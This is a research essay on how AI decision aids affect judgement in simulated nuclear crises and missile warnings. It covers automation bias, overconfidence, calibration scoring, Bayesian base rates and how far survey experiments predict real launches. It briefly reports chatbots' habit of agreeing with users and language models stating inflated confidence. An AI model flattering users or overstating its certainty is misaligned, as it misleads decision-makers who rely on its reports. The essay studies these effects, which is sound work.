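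Nitzl and colleagues infer a "massive time saving" from a different comparison. Seven experienced analysts took an average of 3 hours and 49 minutes to do the task without AI, while the soldiers with AI gave largely the same answers to the factual questions in 30 minutes. But the analysts had no time limit, and the soldiers without AI also took 30 minutes, because the researchers stopped them then. So the comparison can't separate the effect of the AI from that of the deadline.

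The tools helped most with questions that had short, factual answers, such as who controlled the area. On questions that needed an argument, the two groups did not differ significantly. If the same holds for missile warning, AI might quickly establish how many missiles are in flight and where they are heading, but save the president little time in deliberating over whether the other side means to start a war.

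Mistakes by an AI tool can also use up time. One question was which other nations took part in the American air strike that followed the gas attack. The right answer was none, but the AI search gave a different answer. An analyst would have had to read the cited passage to find the error, and one in a hurry might have passed it on. Three soldiers gave up on the automatic labels because of errors, such as people marked as places.

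### Whose minutes does AI save?

In work on autonomous weapons, Horowitz has argued that speed can make a crisis less stable because a state that fears losing quickly to an opponent fighting at machine speed has a reason to strike early. A leader's confidence therefore matters as much as the number of minutes available. A president who is sure that enough submarine missiles would survive can wait, however fast the attack. An AI aid might help by making false alarms easier to recognize, but a leader who trusted its warning completely would see no reason to wait for radar confirmation.

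James Johnson, a scholar of nuclear strategy at the University of Aberdeen, is more concerned that AI will shorten the time for human judgement. As both sides adopt faster sensors and weapons, each has less time to interpret what the other is doing, and commanders who can't keep up come under pressure to leave more to machines. Experiments that fix the decision time can't test whether AI shortens it, because the time available in a real crisis depends on what both sides have built. But they can test whether people with less time rely more on the AI, by randomly giving some participants a shorter deadline.

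Slovic and Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher on cyber policy, see information overload as the greater danger. People who receive more information than they can weigh fall back on quick, intuitive judgements, so even accurate information can make a decision worse if too much arrives at once. The Stanley Center, a US policy organisation, adds that leaders have not yet faced a high-stakes security crisis amid today's digital disinformation, though it also suggests that technology may empower people who have a calming effect.

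If overload is the main problem, what an AI aid replaces matters more than how fast it works. With their tools, the soldiers could read a summary or a direct answer instead of an article. Burga's AI gave participants an assessment to read in addition to the indicators, with no extra time. Researchers could compare the two approaches by giving one group the indicators alone, another the indicators plus an AI summary, and a third the summary with the indicators available on request. If Slovic and Lin are right, the summary would help most when participants saw it instead of the full set of indicators.

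People who see only a summary have less to check it against. Counting the indicators each person opened would show how many used the saved time to look for mistakes.

### How many people it takes to detect 30 seconds

Effects on deliberation time may be too small for the usual studies of leaders and experts to detect. Suppose an AI aid changes average deliberation time by 30 seconds, and individual times have a standard deviation of three minutes. A study would need 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)²/δ² people per group, where σ is the standard deviation and δ is the difference to detect, both in minutes. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false positive at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of that size. With σ = 3 and δ = 0.5, the study would need about 565 people per group, or 1,130 in all.

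Elite samples are rarely that large. If researchers split a sample the size of Kahn and colleagues' 236 cadets into two equal groups, they could reliably detect only differences of about 66 seconds or more. With 50 senior officials in each group, the minimum would be about 100 seconds.

Testing each person both with and without the AI, which could make wargames cheaper, would also reduce the number of people needed here. If people's times with and without the AI had a correlation of 0.6, about 226 people would be enough in total, though the first crisis could still affect how they handled the second.

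A shorter window can also make a difference in decision times easier to detect. If people have only three minutes to decide, their times can't have a standard deviation of three minutes. With a standard deviation of one minute, a study with 63 people per group could detect a 30-second difference, which is a sixth of the window. But if most people use all three minutes, the deadline will shrink the difference as well as the variation, and the researchers may again find no difference.

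## Do AI recommendations make people more certain, and more accurate?

AI advice often makes people more certain and can make them more accurate, but their certainty can rise more than their accuracy. In one laboratory experiment, people who saw a language model's answers to reasoning questions were right more often, yet their overconfidence at least doubled. Other laboratory studies found that access to AI left people's self-assessment unchanged or improved it. No known study of a simulated nuclear crisis has reported both how certain AI advice made people and how often they were right.

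### Confidence, trust and accuracy

Confidence is how likely people think their own judgement is to be right, and trust is how likely they think the aid is to be right. Accuracy is how often judgements are right. An officer who is 60 percent sure that an alert is false might consult an AI system, find that it agrees, and become 90 percent sure. The officer's judgement has not changed, so it is no more accurate, but the officer is now less likely to keep checking.

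An AI system's agreement justifies extra confidence about an alert only if the system would probably have disagreed had the officer been wrong. According to Defense One (2026), a Princeton paper found that chatbots' habit of agreeing with their users gives people a false sense of confidence.

*The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025) describes how very confident people may ignore a correct AI recommendation, while unsure people may accept a wrong one too readily.

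### Scoring a person's certainty

A single probability estimate is hard to judge right or wrong. If a general estimates a 70 percent chance of winning a battle and then loses, the estimate may have been poor or the general may have been unlucky, as the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman points out in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025). Researchers therefore score many estimates together. Someone is well calibrated if the things they call 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time.

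The Brier score is the average squared difference between a person's stated probability of being right and the outcome, which counts as 1 if they were right and 0 if not. Lower is better, and someone who always answers "50 percent" scores 0.25. In this invented example, three officers each judge whether ten simulated alerts are real.

| Officer | Correct judgements | Stated confidence each time | Overconfidence | Brier score |
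|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 6 of 10 | 60% | 0 points | 0.24 |
| With AI, well calibrated | 7 of 10 | 70% | 0 points | 0.21 |
| With AI, overconfident | 7 of 10 | 95% | 25 points | 0.27 |

The overconfident officer is right more often than the officer without AI but has a worse score, because each of the three mistakes adds 0.95², or about 0.90, to the total. If an experiment counted only correct answers, the AI would appear to have helped both of its users equally.

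The Brier score can also mislead when the event is very rare. If one alert in 10,000 is real, an officer who gives every alert a zero probability of being real gets a nearly perfect score of 0.0001 but misses every attack. Researchers who score missile warnings need to report missed attacks and false alarms separately.

### How certain should a warning make someone?

If an aid raises the alarm in 99 percent of real attacks and in 1 percent of cases where there is no attack, the probability that its warning is right still depends on the prior, meaning how likely an attack was before the warning. That probability is not necessarily 99 percent.

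If the prior is 1 in 10,000, a million such occasions include 100 attacks. The aid detects 99 of them and raises false alarms on 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless occasions, so only about 1 percent of its 10,098 warnings are real. If the prior is 10 percent, a million occasions include 100,000 attacks. The aid detects 99,000 of them and raises 9,000 false alarms, so about 92 percent of its warnings are real.

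The aid is equally accurate in both cases. Its warning multiplies the odds of an attack by 99 (0.99 divided by 0.01), but someone who starts near zero still ends up near zero. If a radar with the same error rates also reported an attack, and its errors were independent of the aid's, the person who started at 1 in 10,000 should think the chance is about 50 percent.

Two presidents could receive the same warning and reach opposite conclusions without either showing automation bias. A president who receives it on a quiet day might judge it almost certainly false, while one who receives it after a week of conventional fighting with a nuclear power might judge it almost certainly real. Deference is a bias only if it exceeds what the aid's accuracy and the prior probability of an attack justify, and few experiments state how much deference that is.

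Kahn and colleagues counted every switch to wrong advice as automation bias, however accurate the participant had reason to think the adviser was. In their conventional aircraft task, a reasonable benchmark might be to switch when you think the adviser is more accurate than you are. The civilians did little better than guessing during practice, so they had reason to follow almost any competent adviser. The cadets, who got 77 percent right, would have been justified in rejecting an adviser that was right 70 percent of the time. Some of the gap in "bias" between the two groups may therefore reflect sensible judgements about their own ability, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

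Tao Burga's nuclear experiment also lacks a stated benchmark. The AI in his reliable-AI group got four practice crises roughly right, but if each crisis were an independent test, a system that was wrong a third of the time would do that about one time in five. The prior is also unclear. If one of the four practice crises ended in a North Korean launch, participants could reasonably have put the chance of a launch at around 25 percent when the last crisis began, far higher than a warning officer would assume on an ordinary day.

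### The estimate at which people launched

Burga's participants were more likely to launch than to hold fire when they put the chance of a North Korean attack above about 61 percent. This cutoff comes from a logistic regression, which estimated the probability of launching at each level of perceived risk. The cutoff for GPT-3.5, which took the same survey, was about 54 percent.

The estimates correctly classified 89.2 percent of people's decisions, but most people held fire. In the last crisis, guessing that everyone would hold fire would have been right about 84 percent of the time. Burga also reports a more informative statistic. A randomly chosen launch would have had a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen decision to hold fire more than 94 percent of the time.

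The AI's figure in the last crisis, 67 percent, was only slightly above the 61 percent cutoff past which people tended to launch. Someone who started at 20 percent and moved only halfway to the AI's figure would have ended up at about 44 percent and probably held fire. This may help explain why about two-thirds of the reliable-AI group did not launch. A higher figure, such as 90 percent, could have produced many more launches, although Burga did not vary the number.

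A cutoff of 61 percent makes sense if a mistaken strike is about 1.6 times as bad as failing to strike before a real attack (61 divided by 39). Few participants are likely to have calculated this, and many may have launched once an attack seemed more likely than not. A leader who considered a mistaken nuclear strike 20 times as bad would need to be 95 percent sure of an attack before launching.

A leader's cutoff determines how far a good aid could push them towards war. After a warning from the aid with 99 percent detection and 1 percent false alarms, someone with a 61 percent cutoff should launch if the prior was above about 1.6 percent. Someone with a 95 percent cutoff should launch only if it was above about 17 percent.

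### What crisis studies recorded about confidence

Burga's summary gives participants' risk estimates but does not report how sure they were of them. The estimates do not measure this confidence. Someone may say "50 percent" because strong evidence points both ways or because they have no idea.

Horowitz and Kahn did not ask people in their aircraft study how confident they felt. They measured self-confidence by the number of practice aircraft a person identified correctly, and "high confidence" in the adviser means that the text described it as extensively tested. People who did well in practice probably felt surer of themselves, but the measure can't identify people who did badly and still felt sure, who matter most in a study of overconfidence.

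Self-confidence matters because it can affect how much people rely on an AI. Chong and colleagues (2022) found that people often blame themselves for a poor result and keep relying on an AI that performs badly. A warning officer who took the blame for a system's mistake might likewise trust it more in the next alert.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that future studies measure people's trust in the system before and after they receive its advice. Researchers could also measure people's confidence in their own answers at both points, which would show whether cadets who kept their first answer distrusted the algorithm or were sure of what they had seen.

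Studies of officials have recorded uncertainty only in general terms. According to the VCU Wilder School, the professionals in Whyte's research reported more uncertainty when AI was in charge. There was no correct answer to score them against, so their uncertainty may have been excessive or justified.

### Confidence and accuracy in the laboratory

Outside military settings, researchers have measured confidence and accuracy together. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, asked people yes-or-no questions that needed reasoning. A computer program generated the questions so that language models were unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Participants answered each question and estimated how likely they were to be right. Some then saw an answer from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, others saw both an answer and the model's confidence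 in it, and a control group saw neither. Everyone could then revise their answer and confidence.

On their own, people were right 66 percent of the time and thought they were right 70 percent of the time, so they were overconfident by about 4 points. Seeing a model's answer, with or without its confidence, raised accuracy by 5.6 to 7 points. It also raised overconfidence by 4.2 points when people saw only the answer, and by 7.6 points when they also saw the model's confidence.

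The effects came almost entirely from people who had been less sure than average of their first answer. When they saw only the model's answer, their accuracy rose by 8.6 points and their overconfidence by 7.0. When they also saw the model's confidence, their accuracy rose by 11.9 points and their overconfidence by 14.1. People who had been surer than average did not change on either measure. If leaders behave similarly, an aid would have the strongest effect on those who are still undecided.

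Sun and colleagues argue that overconfidence is harmless when people only have to pick an answer, but harmful when they commit more resources the surer they feel. A launch decision is an extreme case, because added certainty makes no difference until it takes the person past their cutoff for launching. Someone whose evidence justifies 75 percent certainty and whose cutoff is 80 percent should not launch, but 7.6 points of overconfidence would raise their certainty to 82.6 percent, and they would launch.

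Other work also finds that people overrate their performance when they use AI. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people used AI to solve 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test. They scored three points higher than a reference population but overestimated their scores by four points. According to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, the published research covers two experiments with about 500 participants, who could earn extra pay by judging their performance accurately.

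*Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) describes a learning study with 85 participants. They felt they understood the material well after using a standard AI assistant, but learned less with it than with assistants designed to make them think. Defense One reports that a Wharton paper from January found people using language models spend less and less time checking the results, which the paper calls "cognitive surrender".

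Two other recent experiments suggest the opposite. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people in five groups predicted how many of six test questions they would answer correctly. All five groups underestimated their scores on average, by 0.93 questions in the group without AI and 0.53 in the group with an ordinary AI assistant, but the differences among the five groups were not statistically significant. AI also did not significantly change how well people's confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones.

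The second measure matters because someone can be well calibrated and still be unable to tell which alerts are real. If one alert in five is real, an officer who says "20 percent" every time is perfectly calibrated but gives no help in telling real alerts from false ones.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with access to language models were more confident and better calibrated than those without. Both groups were badly overconfident. When they said they were 100 percent sure, novices with AI scored about 45 percent and those without it about 35 percent.

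The results need not conflict, because overconfidence grows only if confidence rises more than accuracy. An aid that greatly improves people's answers can make them both surer and better calibrated. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, confidence rose more than accuracy. In a missile-warning centre, the effect on overconfidence would depend on how much the aid improved judgements about real attacks, which is the hardest thing to measure.

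### Does it help to state the machine's uncertainty?

In Sun and colleagues' experiment, showing participants the model's confidence made their overconfidence worse and did not significantly improve their accuracy. When the model said it was 80 to 90 percent sure, its answer did not make people more accurate but still made them more overconfident. Participants may have trusted the answer because of a figure like "85 percent," which for these models was a reason for doubt.

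How an aid displays uncertainty may also affect people's confidence in their own answers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared a language model that showed no uncertainty with three versions that marked it on small pieces of text, on the relations the model stated, or on the whole answer. On a five-point scale, average confidence in the model's answers was between 3.4 and 3.6 in all four groups, with no significant difference. But people who saw uncertainty marked on small pieces of text were more confident in their own final answers than those who saw it marked on relations.

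An AI's stated confidence can help only if it is roughly accurate, and the confidence that language models state often isn't. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models reported 88 percent confidence on average but were right 79 percent of the time. They also lowered their confidence too little as questions became harder. A missile alert is hard and unfamiliar, so a language model's stated confidence would probably be least reliable there.

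*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) tested models' confidence in multiple-choice answers, using Brier scores among other measures. Researchers asked models how confident they were in each of four options, only one of which could be right. The confidence figures totaled roughly 198 to 315 percent when the model had supplied the answer itself, and roughly 135 to 243 percent when the user had supplied it.

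The same fault in a warning aid could be dangerous because officials might ask about only one possibility. In an invented example, an officer asks a language model how likely it is that a heat signature is an attack, and it answers 80 percent. Asked separately about a missile test, a space launch and a sensor fault, it answers 50, 40 and 30 percent. The four figures total 200 percent, and scaling them to total 100 lowers the chance of an attack to 40 percent, below the cutoff at which Burga's participants tended to launch. Asking about every explanation is an easy check, but scaling the figures down assumes that the model exaggerated all four equally.

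These results concern general language models. A narrower system that classifies sensor readings could report well-calibrated probabilities if engineers had enough real cases to adjust it against, but they have none for nuclear attacks.

### Horowitz's cycle of trust

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz divides the life cycle of trust in a technology into three periods. In the automation bias period, people overestimate the technology. In the trust gap period, early disappointments have lowered expectations while the technology has kept improving. In the calibrated period, people have learned from experience to expect what the technology can actually do.

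Early on, the danger in a warning centre is that officers believe a false alarm. During a trust gap, they might disregard an accurate system that could have exposed a false alarm or given them more time. Horowitz gives the example of Union generals in the American Civil War, who preferred familiar muzzle-loading guns to better breech-loading and repeating rifles. He adds that a small trust gap might help guard against automation bias in detecting missile attacks.

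An earlier version of the cycle, which Horowitz published with Kahn in 2023, ends instead with users of a mature technology settling into stable overconfidence. Researchers could tell the two versions apart by asking users how often a system is right and comparing their answers with its record, as the invented figures below illustrate.

| Year of use | System's actual accuracy | Users' estimate | Gap | Interpretation |
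|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 95% | +15 points | Automation bias period |
| 3 | 90% | 70% | −20 points | Trust gap period |
| 6, if the 2026 version is right | 95% | 95% | 0 points | Calibrated period |
| 6, if the 2023 version is right | 95% | 99% | +4 points | Stable overconfidence |

No study described so far has followed the same users and the same system for years. Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a little knowledge of AI relied on it most, but they compared different people at one time, so their finding can't show that anyone moves through these periods.

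The cycle is also hard to disprove as it stands. Because it has no dates, a finding of too much trust can be assigned to the first period and a finding of too little to the second. Horowitz calls the model notional and notes that some technologies, such as MP3 players, grew steadily without a hype cycle, and that early accidents could turn an organisation against a technology altogether. A fair test would need an advance prediction, for instance that trust in a particular aid will fall below the level its accuracy justifies after its first public failure and recover within a set number of years.

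Frequent updates to AI systems complicate such a test. If the developer replaces a model every few months, officers may carry over trust they formed with an older version, and the next replacement may come before anyone has learned how much to trust the current one.

People may also trust AI more for some uses than for others. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), which reports a survey of 111 national security professionals, warns that misjudging AI can lead people to over-rely on it in some areas and underestimate it in others. Their average opinion of AI in general could then look well calibrated even if they trusted a targeting tool too much and a warning system too little.

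### Learning without attacks

People usually become well calibrated through feedback. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, but people judging nuclear warnings have no series of real attacks to learn from. The lack of real attacks also affects warning algorithms, which engineers would have to train on simulated data, as Horowitz notes.

The problem extends to national security in general. Friedman observes that important events are rare, officials seldom state explicit probabilities, and the most important judgements are often classified. The best substitute may be forecasts about other events. The Good Judgment Project collected nearly a million forecasts about international politics from thousands of people and found that they tended to be overconfident, but Friedman cautions that it's hard to know how far this applies to national security officials.

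Burga calls the feedback in his practice crises a noisy signal, because a yes-or-no outcome is little help in judging whether an estimate of 30 percent was good. A real leader might get no feedback at all. If a president destroyed an enemy's missiles in a pre-emptive strike, perhaps nobody would ever find out whether the enemy had meant to fire them.

Operators get clearer feedback on false alarms than on their ability to identify a real attack. They learn that an alarm was false within the hour, when nothing lands. Missile tests and space launches show whether sensors can detect a launch, but not whether analysts can recognise an attack. Even if the sensors detected 20 out of 20 test launches, their true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 86 percent.

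An aid that assessed the situation once a day with a 1 percent false alarm rate would give three or four false alarms a year. Officers could spend whole careers with it and never see correct warnings, so they would learn to dismiss them all. Under normal conditions, with a prior of 1 in 10,000, dismissing a warning would be correct about 99 percent of the time. But in a severe crisis, when the prior might be 10 percent, the same habit would lead them to dismiss a warning that was 92 percent likely to be real.

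## How far can a simulated choice predict a real launch decision?

Simulated choices can't predict how often leaders would launch nuclear weapons on an AI system's advice. They may show that such advice can push people towards a launch, and how it does so. Even that is uncertain, because researchers who compared survey answers with real behaviour found close agreement in one case and almost none in another. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so nobody can make the same comparison for a nuclear launch.

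### Four differences at once

External validity is the extent to which a finding holds for people, versions of the treatment, outcomes and settings other than those studied. In *External Validity*, Findley, Kikuta and Denly (2021) say that researchers generalise a finding when they apply it to the population they sampled, and transport it when they apply it to a different population, which is harder. Researchers could generalise the results of Tao Burga's nuclear experiment to other laypeople, but would have to transport them to apply them to a president.

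| | Typical experiment | Real launch decision |
|---|---|---|
| People | Members of the public, students or some officials | A president, a few advisers and the officers who assess the warning |
| Treatment | A short text labelled as AI output | A system that its users may have trusted for years |
| Outcome | A ticked box | An order that could kill millions |
| Setting | A questionnaire | A crisis with fear, advisers, drills and procedure |

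A launch decision differs from most experiments in its participants, treatment, outcome and setting, so differences between the public and officials are only part of the problem. A finding might hold when only the treatment or only the outcome changes, yet fail when both change.

Findley and colleagues express the measured effect as the sum of the true effect in the target population and several errors. Random assignment removes the errors that come from comparing unlike groups, but not those that come from studying the wrong people, setting or time, or from using the wrong treatment or outcome. In this invented example, two very different combinations of true effect and error produce the 22.6-point rise in launches that Burga measured, ignoring chance.

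| | True effect on real leaders | Error from people, setting and time | Error from treatment and outcome | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | +8 points | +6 points | +8.6 points | +22.6 points |
| World B | +40 points | −5 points | −12.4 points | +22.6 points |

A larger sample would make the 22.6 more precise without showing which world we live in.

### A text box and a trusted system

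Burga's participants knew their AI only through a written assessment, whereas a warning officer would know a real aid's name, quirks and past mistakes. Survey respondents who see the label "AI" instead rely on their opinion of AI in general, which for many people means chatbots.

Long experience could increase deference even among people who reason carefully. After n correct results in a row, someone who initially considered every level of a system's reliability equally likely should expect the next result to be correct with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). That probability is 83 percent after four correct results, as in Burga's practice rounds, and 99.9 percent after 1,000. But this reasoning holds only if the next case resembles the earlier ones, and a thousand correct results on quiet days are little evidence of how a system will behave when its sensors show something new.

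Presenting the AI's advice in a text box could also exaggerate its influence. Participants know the researchers put the advice there for a reason, and may assume they are supposed to use it. By contrast, a president who hears in passing that an AI system agrees with the generals might hardly notice.

### A ticked box and an order

Survey respondents could overstate their willingness to launch in a real crisis, because their choice has no real consequences, or understate it, because some people don't want to tell a researcher that they would kill millions. A real order also takes several steps, and a president could stop at any of them.

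An officer in a warning centre has to say how likely it is that an attack is under way, and Burga's participants did something similar when they estimated the risk from 0 to 100 percent. Choosing a nuclear strike in a survey is much less like ordering one. Burga's finding that the false warning raised people's risk estimates may therefore be better evidence about warning officers than the launch rates are about presidents.

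### A questionnaire and a crisis

People usually answer questionnaires alone, at a time they choose, and can stop whenever they like. In a crisis, advisers might catch a machine's error or repeat it. Fear might also make simple things difficult, as noise and confusion did for Borger in the Nuclear Biscuit simulation.

Procedure may affect a launch decision as much as fear does. If the rules forbade officers to report an attack until radar confirmed it, their trust in an AI system that reads satellite data would make little difference until the radar showed something. If the rules instead told officers to pass on every AI alert above a certain level, alerts would reach the president even when the officers doubted them. An experiment on individuals measures how much AI advice sways them when no such rule applies.

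### More deference in a crisis, or less?

Burga gives reasons why automation bias could be weaker or stronger in a real crisis than in his experiment. If people follow machines mainly to save effort, leaders facing nuclear war would be far more willing to think for themselves. Marcoccia and colleagues' quiz experiments offer some support for this, since people followed wrong AI advice less when money was at stake, though they still trusted it too much. Senior decision-makers may also be more sceptical of AI than Burga's participants, better at keeping many facts in mind, and more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons.

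On the other hand, stress, complexity and time pressure make it harder to think clearly, and Burga notes that mental load increases automation bias. A real system might be far more opaque than his, and years of reliable performance might make a failure seem impossible.

These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because vigilance makes people want to check the machine, while stress and opacity limit their ability to do so. Even a general who badly wants to check a system that has just weighed 5,000 signals can do little in two minutes except ask it for an explanation.

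Reluctance to use nuclear weapons raises how sure people must be before they launch, but it does not make them better at spotting a false warning. Burga's participants tended to launch if they put the chance of an attack above about 61 percent. If a false AI warning moved one of them from 20 to 65 percent, that participant would launch. A stressed president might defer more to the AI and move from 20 to 85 percent, but would still hold fire if his threshold for launching were 95 percent. A real crisis could therefore bring more automation bias than an experiment but fewer mistaken launches.

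The president in this example could still start a war by mistake. A second misleading report, only three and a half times as likely in a real attack as in a false alarm, would raise his estimate from 85 to just over 95 percent. Researchers who counted only launches would miss how close he had come to launching.

None of the experiments on AI advice described so far varied how frightened people were, so the arguments about stress rest on research in other fields. Researchers could partly test these arguments by adding mental load, though not fear, for example by having some participants remember a string of numbers while they judged the warning.

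### When researchers compared answers with behaviour

Some Swiss municipalities used to hold referendums on whether individual immigrants should become citizens. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant and cast a secret ballot. *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) used these votes to test how well surveys predict real choices. In 2014, more than ten years after the referendums ended, the researchers showed profiles of invented applicants to 1,979 citizens from the same municipalities. The profiles listed the same kinds of facts as the leaflets, including country of origin, education and language skills.

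In the real referendums, applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were about 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than similar applicants from the Netherlands. A high level of education lowered the chance of rejection by about 3 points. The effects in the survey were similar. In the best of five layouts, a table showing two applicants side by side, the estimates were within 2 points of the real effects on average.

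This result is encouraging, but the test was a favourable one. Several of the real effects, such as those of age and sex, were close to zero, which makes a small average error easier to achieve. The analysis also included only people who said they had voted in such referendums, so they had faced the question before, whereas no living leader has had to decide whether to respond to a nuclear attack. The layout most like the real leaflets, a short paragraph about one applicant, was not the most accurate, so making a simulation look more realistic does not always improve its predictions.

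In a stricter test in Germany, employers' survey answers predicted their real decisions poorly. Forster and Neugebauer (2024), in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, sent 3,002 fictitious applications to employers advertising apprenticeships and recorded which ones invited the applicant to the next stage. Eight weeks later they asked the same employers, who did not know about the earlier test, to judge nearly identical applicants in a survey, and 480 completed it.

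| | Real applications | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a Turkish name, compared with a German one | −7.0 points | −0.1 points (not significant) |
| Effect of having started college and left, compared with never having gone | +2.8 points (not significant) | −5.0 points |
| Average invitation rate | 54% | 59% |

The survey did not detect the discrimination against applicants with Turkish names, and it showed a penalty for leaving college that did not appear in real invitations. Employers' overall invitation rates were similar in the survey and in practice, though this may be a coincidence because the survey also included other kinds of applicants. A survey can therefore roughly match the overall rate of a decision while misestimating how particular factors affect it.

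Forster and Neugebauer tried to make the survey realistic by including a cover letter, a CV and a school certificate for each applicant. The answers matched behaviour no better among employers who spent longer on the survey, or who were less inclined to give socially acceptable answers. Earlier comparisons had also produced mixed results. Forster and Neugebauer speculate that surveys may predict low-stakes decisions, such as forwarding an email, better than higher-stakes ones, such as inviting someone to an interview. If so, they would be worst at predicting a decision to launch nuclear weapons.

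Both tests, however, asked people what they would do, while some AI experiments observe deference directly. In Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft task, a participant who gave up a right answer after bad advice really did defer to the adviser, and only the aircraft and the consequences were imaginary. The employers could leave a prejudice out of their survey answers, but people are less likely to hide deference they haven't noticed. Lushenko's officers were more like the employers, since they reported how far they would trust various AI systems. Burga's participants fall in between, because they really took in the AI's assessment but only imagined the launch.

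In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), Reid Pauly studied the declassified records of 26 US wargames. The officials and other experts who played were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, whether or not the opponent had them, as real leaders have been since 1945. This match is weak evidence that wargames predict real decisions, because any method that always predicted restraint would fit the historical record equally well. Neither the games nor the record can show how AI advice would have changed the choices.

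### Does a more vivid simulation help?

Showing people a video is one way to make a survey feel more real. *The Promise of AI-Generated Video Designs for Survey Experiments in International Relations* (2026), a preprint that had not been peer-reviewed when it was posted in July, compares four ways of presenting a scenario: an AI-generated video, a long text with AI-generated images, a plain long text and a short text.

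The video's effects were statistically indistinguishable from those of the long text without images, and marginally weaker than those of the long text with images. The researchers had expected the video to provoke the strongest emotions and the largest shifts in policy preferences. All three longer versions outperformed the short text on every measure except attentiveness.

The result suggests that the length of a scenario can affect the size of an effect. If one team describes an AI warning in 50 words and another uses 500, they may find different effects even if the warning and the participants are the same. The experiment did not compare reactions with real behaviour, so the stronger reactions were not necessarily more realistic. A more vivid scenario could make people react more than they would in a crisis.

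### How the description of a strike changes approval

Answers about nuclear strikes also change with the outcomes described. In 2024 Slovic and his colleagues presented the Iran scenario from *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* to 2,957 American adults. They randomly varied how many American troops would die if the ground war continued, and whether a nuclear strike to end it sooner would kill 100,000 or 2 million Iranian civilians.

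When the scenario gave no number of troop deaths, about 14 percent of respondents preferred the smaller strike and 15 percent the larger one. With 40,000 troops at risk, support rose to 50 percent for the smaller strike and about 36 percent for the larger one. Even when only 100 troops would die, more than 20 percent of respondents preferred a nuclear strike.

People may have consistent reasons for accepting a strike to save 40,000 troops but not to save 100. A clearer kind of instability appeared in a later question, when respondents who had seen only one strike saw both, alongside the ground war.

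| Strike offered in the first question | Chose a strike at first | Chose either strike when offered both |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 deaths | 31.6% | 32.2% |
| 2 million deaths | 27.6% | 40.0% |

Among those who had first seen only the larger strike, 169 people moved from the ground war to the smaller strike, which many described as a lesser evil, and 23 moved from the larger strike to the ground war. Some of the 169 may simply have considered 2 million deaths too many and 100,000 acceptable, which is a consistent view. But the earlier question had changed how people answered the later one. When both groups chose from the same three options, their support for a strike still differed by about 8 points (95 percent confidence interval roughly 4 to 12), which is unlikely to be due to chance.

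If an AI warning raised support for a strike by 8 points, its effect would be no larger than that of answering a different question a few minutes earlier. A fair comparison between an AI group and a control group would have to keep everything else on the screen identical, including question order.

Support also differs between surveys. In a 2017 study by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, who created the Iran scenario, 20,000 troops were at risk, and about 56 percent of people approved of the smaller strike and 48 percent of the larger, according to Scientific American. Slovic and his colleagues found less support even with 40,000 troops at risk. Changes in public opinion, the wording of the question or the choice of participants could explain the gap. Slovic told the magazine that one of the main lessons was "how unstable the response is".

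### A rate of launch and a direction of influence

Predicting how often AI advice would lead to a mistaken launch requires knowing how many false alarms would reach a leader and how likely the leader would be to act on each. If two reached a president each decade, the 31.4 percent launch rate of Burga's reliable-AI group would produce about six mistaken launches in 100 years. If a real president would launch in one such case out of a thousand, the expected number would be one in 5,000 years. We cannot tell from the experiment which launch rate is closer to a real president's.

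Showing that a mechanism exists takes less evidence than predicting a real launch decision. If people who receive a false AI warning launch more often than similar people who do not, then confident machine advice can make people more willing to strike. Daniel Post, discussing the nuclear surveys with Scientific American, pointed out that presidents are human too. The mechanism would still exist if the effect on a president were a tenth as large as in the experiment.

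The claim would fail if the effect disappeared or reversed in real life, as the penalty for leaving college did. Confidence in the direction of an effect should therefore depend on finding it under many conditions, some with real stakes. The reviews that Burga cites found automation bias in aviation and health care, where mistakes can kill. But Shereshevsky's Israeli participants were warier of AI intelligence than of human intelligence. The direction appears to depend on the task and on people's experience with the system. A careful claim would be something like "after a run of good results, and when there is little time to check, a machine can persuade people to launch a strike".

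Researchers could also test whether an effect fades as the stakes rise. Suppose they paid people nothing, £10 or £100 for correctly deciding whether an alarm was real. If a false AI warning raised mistaken launches by 20, 18 and 17 percentage points at those three levels, some effect would probably remain at higher stakes. If the increases were 20, 11 and 3 points, greater care might eliminate the effect. Either conclusion would extrapolate far beyond £100, because no ethical experiment can reproduce the stakes of a nuclear war.

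### Studying the people who sit at the consoles

A more informative study would have serving warning crews work at realistic consoles for a long time, then let the AI fail without notice. The training simulations that Burga recommends could also test how much operators defer to the AI.

In a hypothetical study, 60 crews train once a week for a year on a copy of their equipment that includes an AI aid. The aid gives accurate assessments until one drill, when it reports a mass launch while radar shows nothing. The researchers randomly assign each crew to receive this false report in week 4, 26 or 52. They record whether the crew reports an attack, how long it takes and whether it asks for a second source. If crews accept the false report more often in week 52 than in week 4, long experience with an accurate aid probably makes them more likely to defer to it.

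This study would come closer to a real warning on all four dimensions. The participants do the job, have experience with the aid, and would really have to report an attack. They also work with colleagues, drills and procedures around them. But each crew can be surprised only once, so the study would yield 60 observations, or 20 at each point in the year. With that sample, the researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 45 percentage points or more between week 4 and week 52. Crews that met the failure early might also warn the others.

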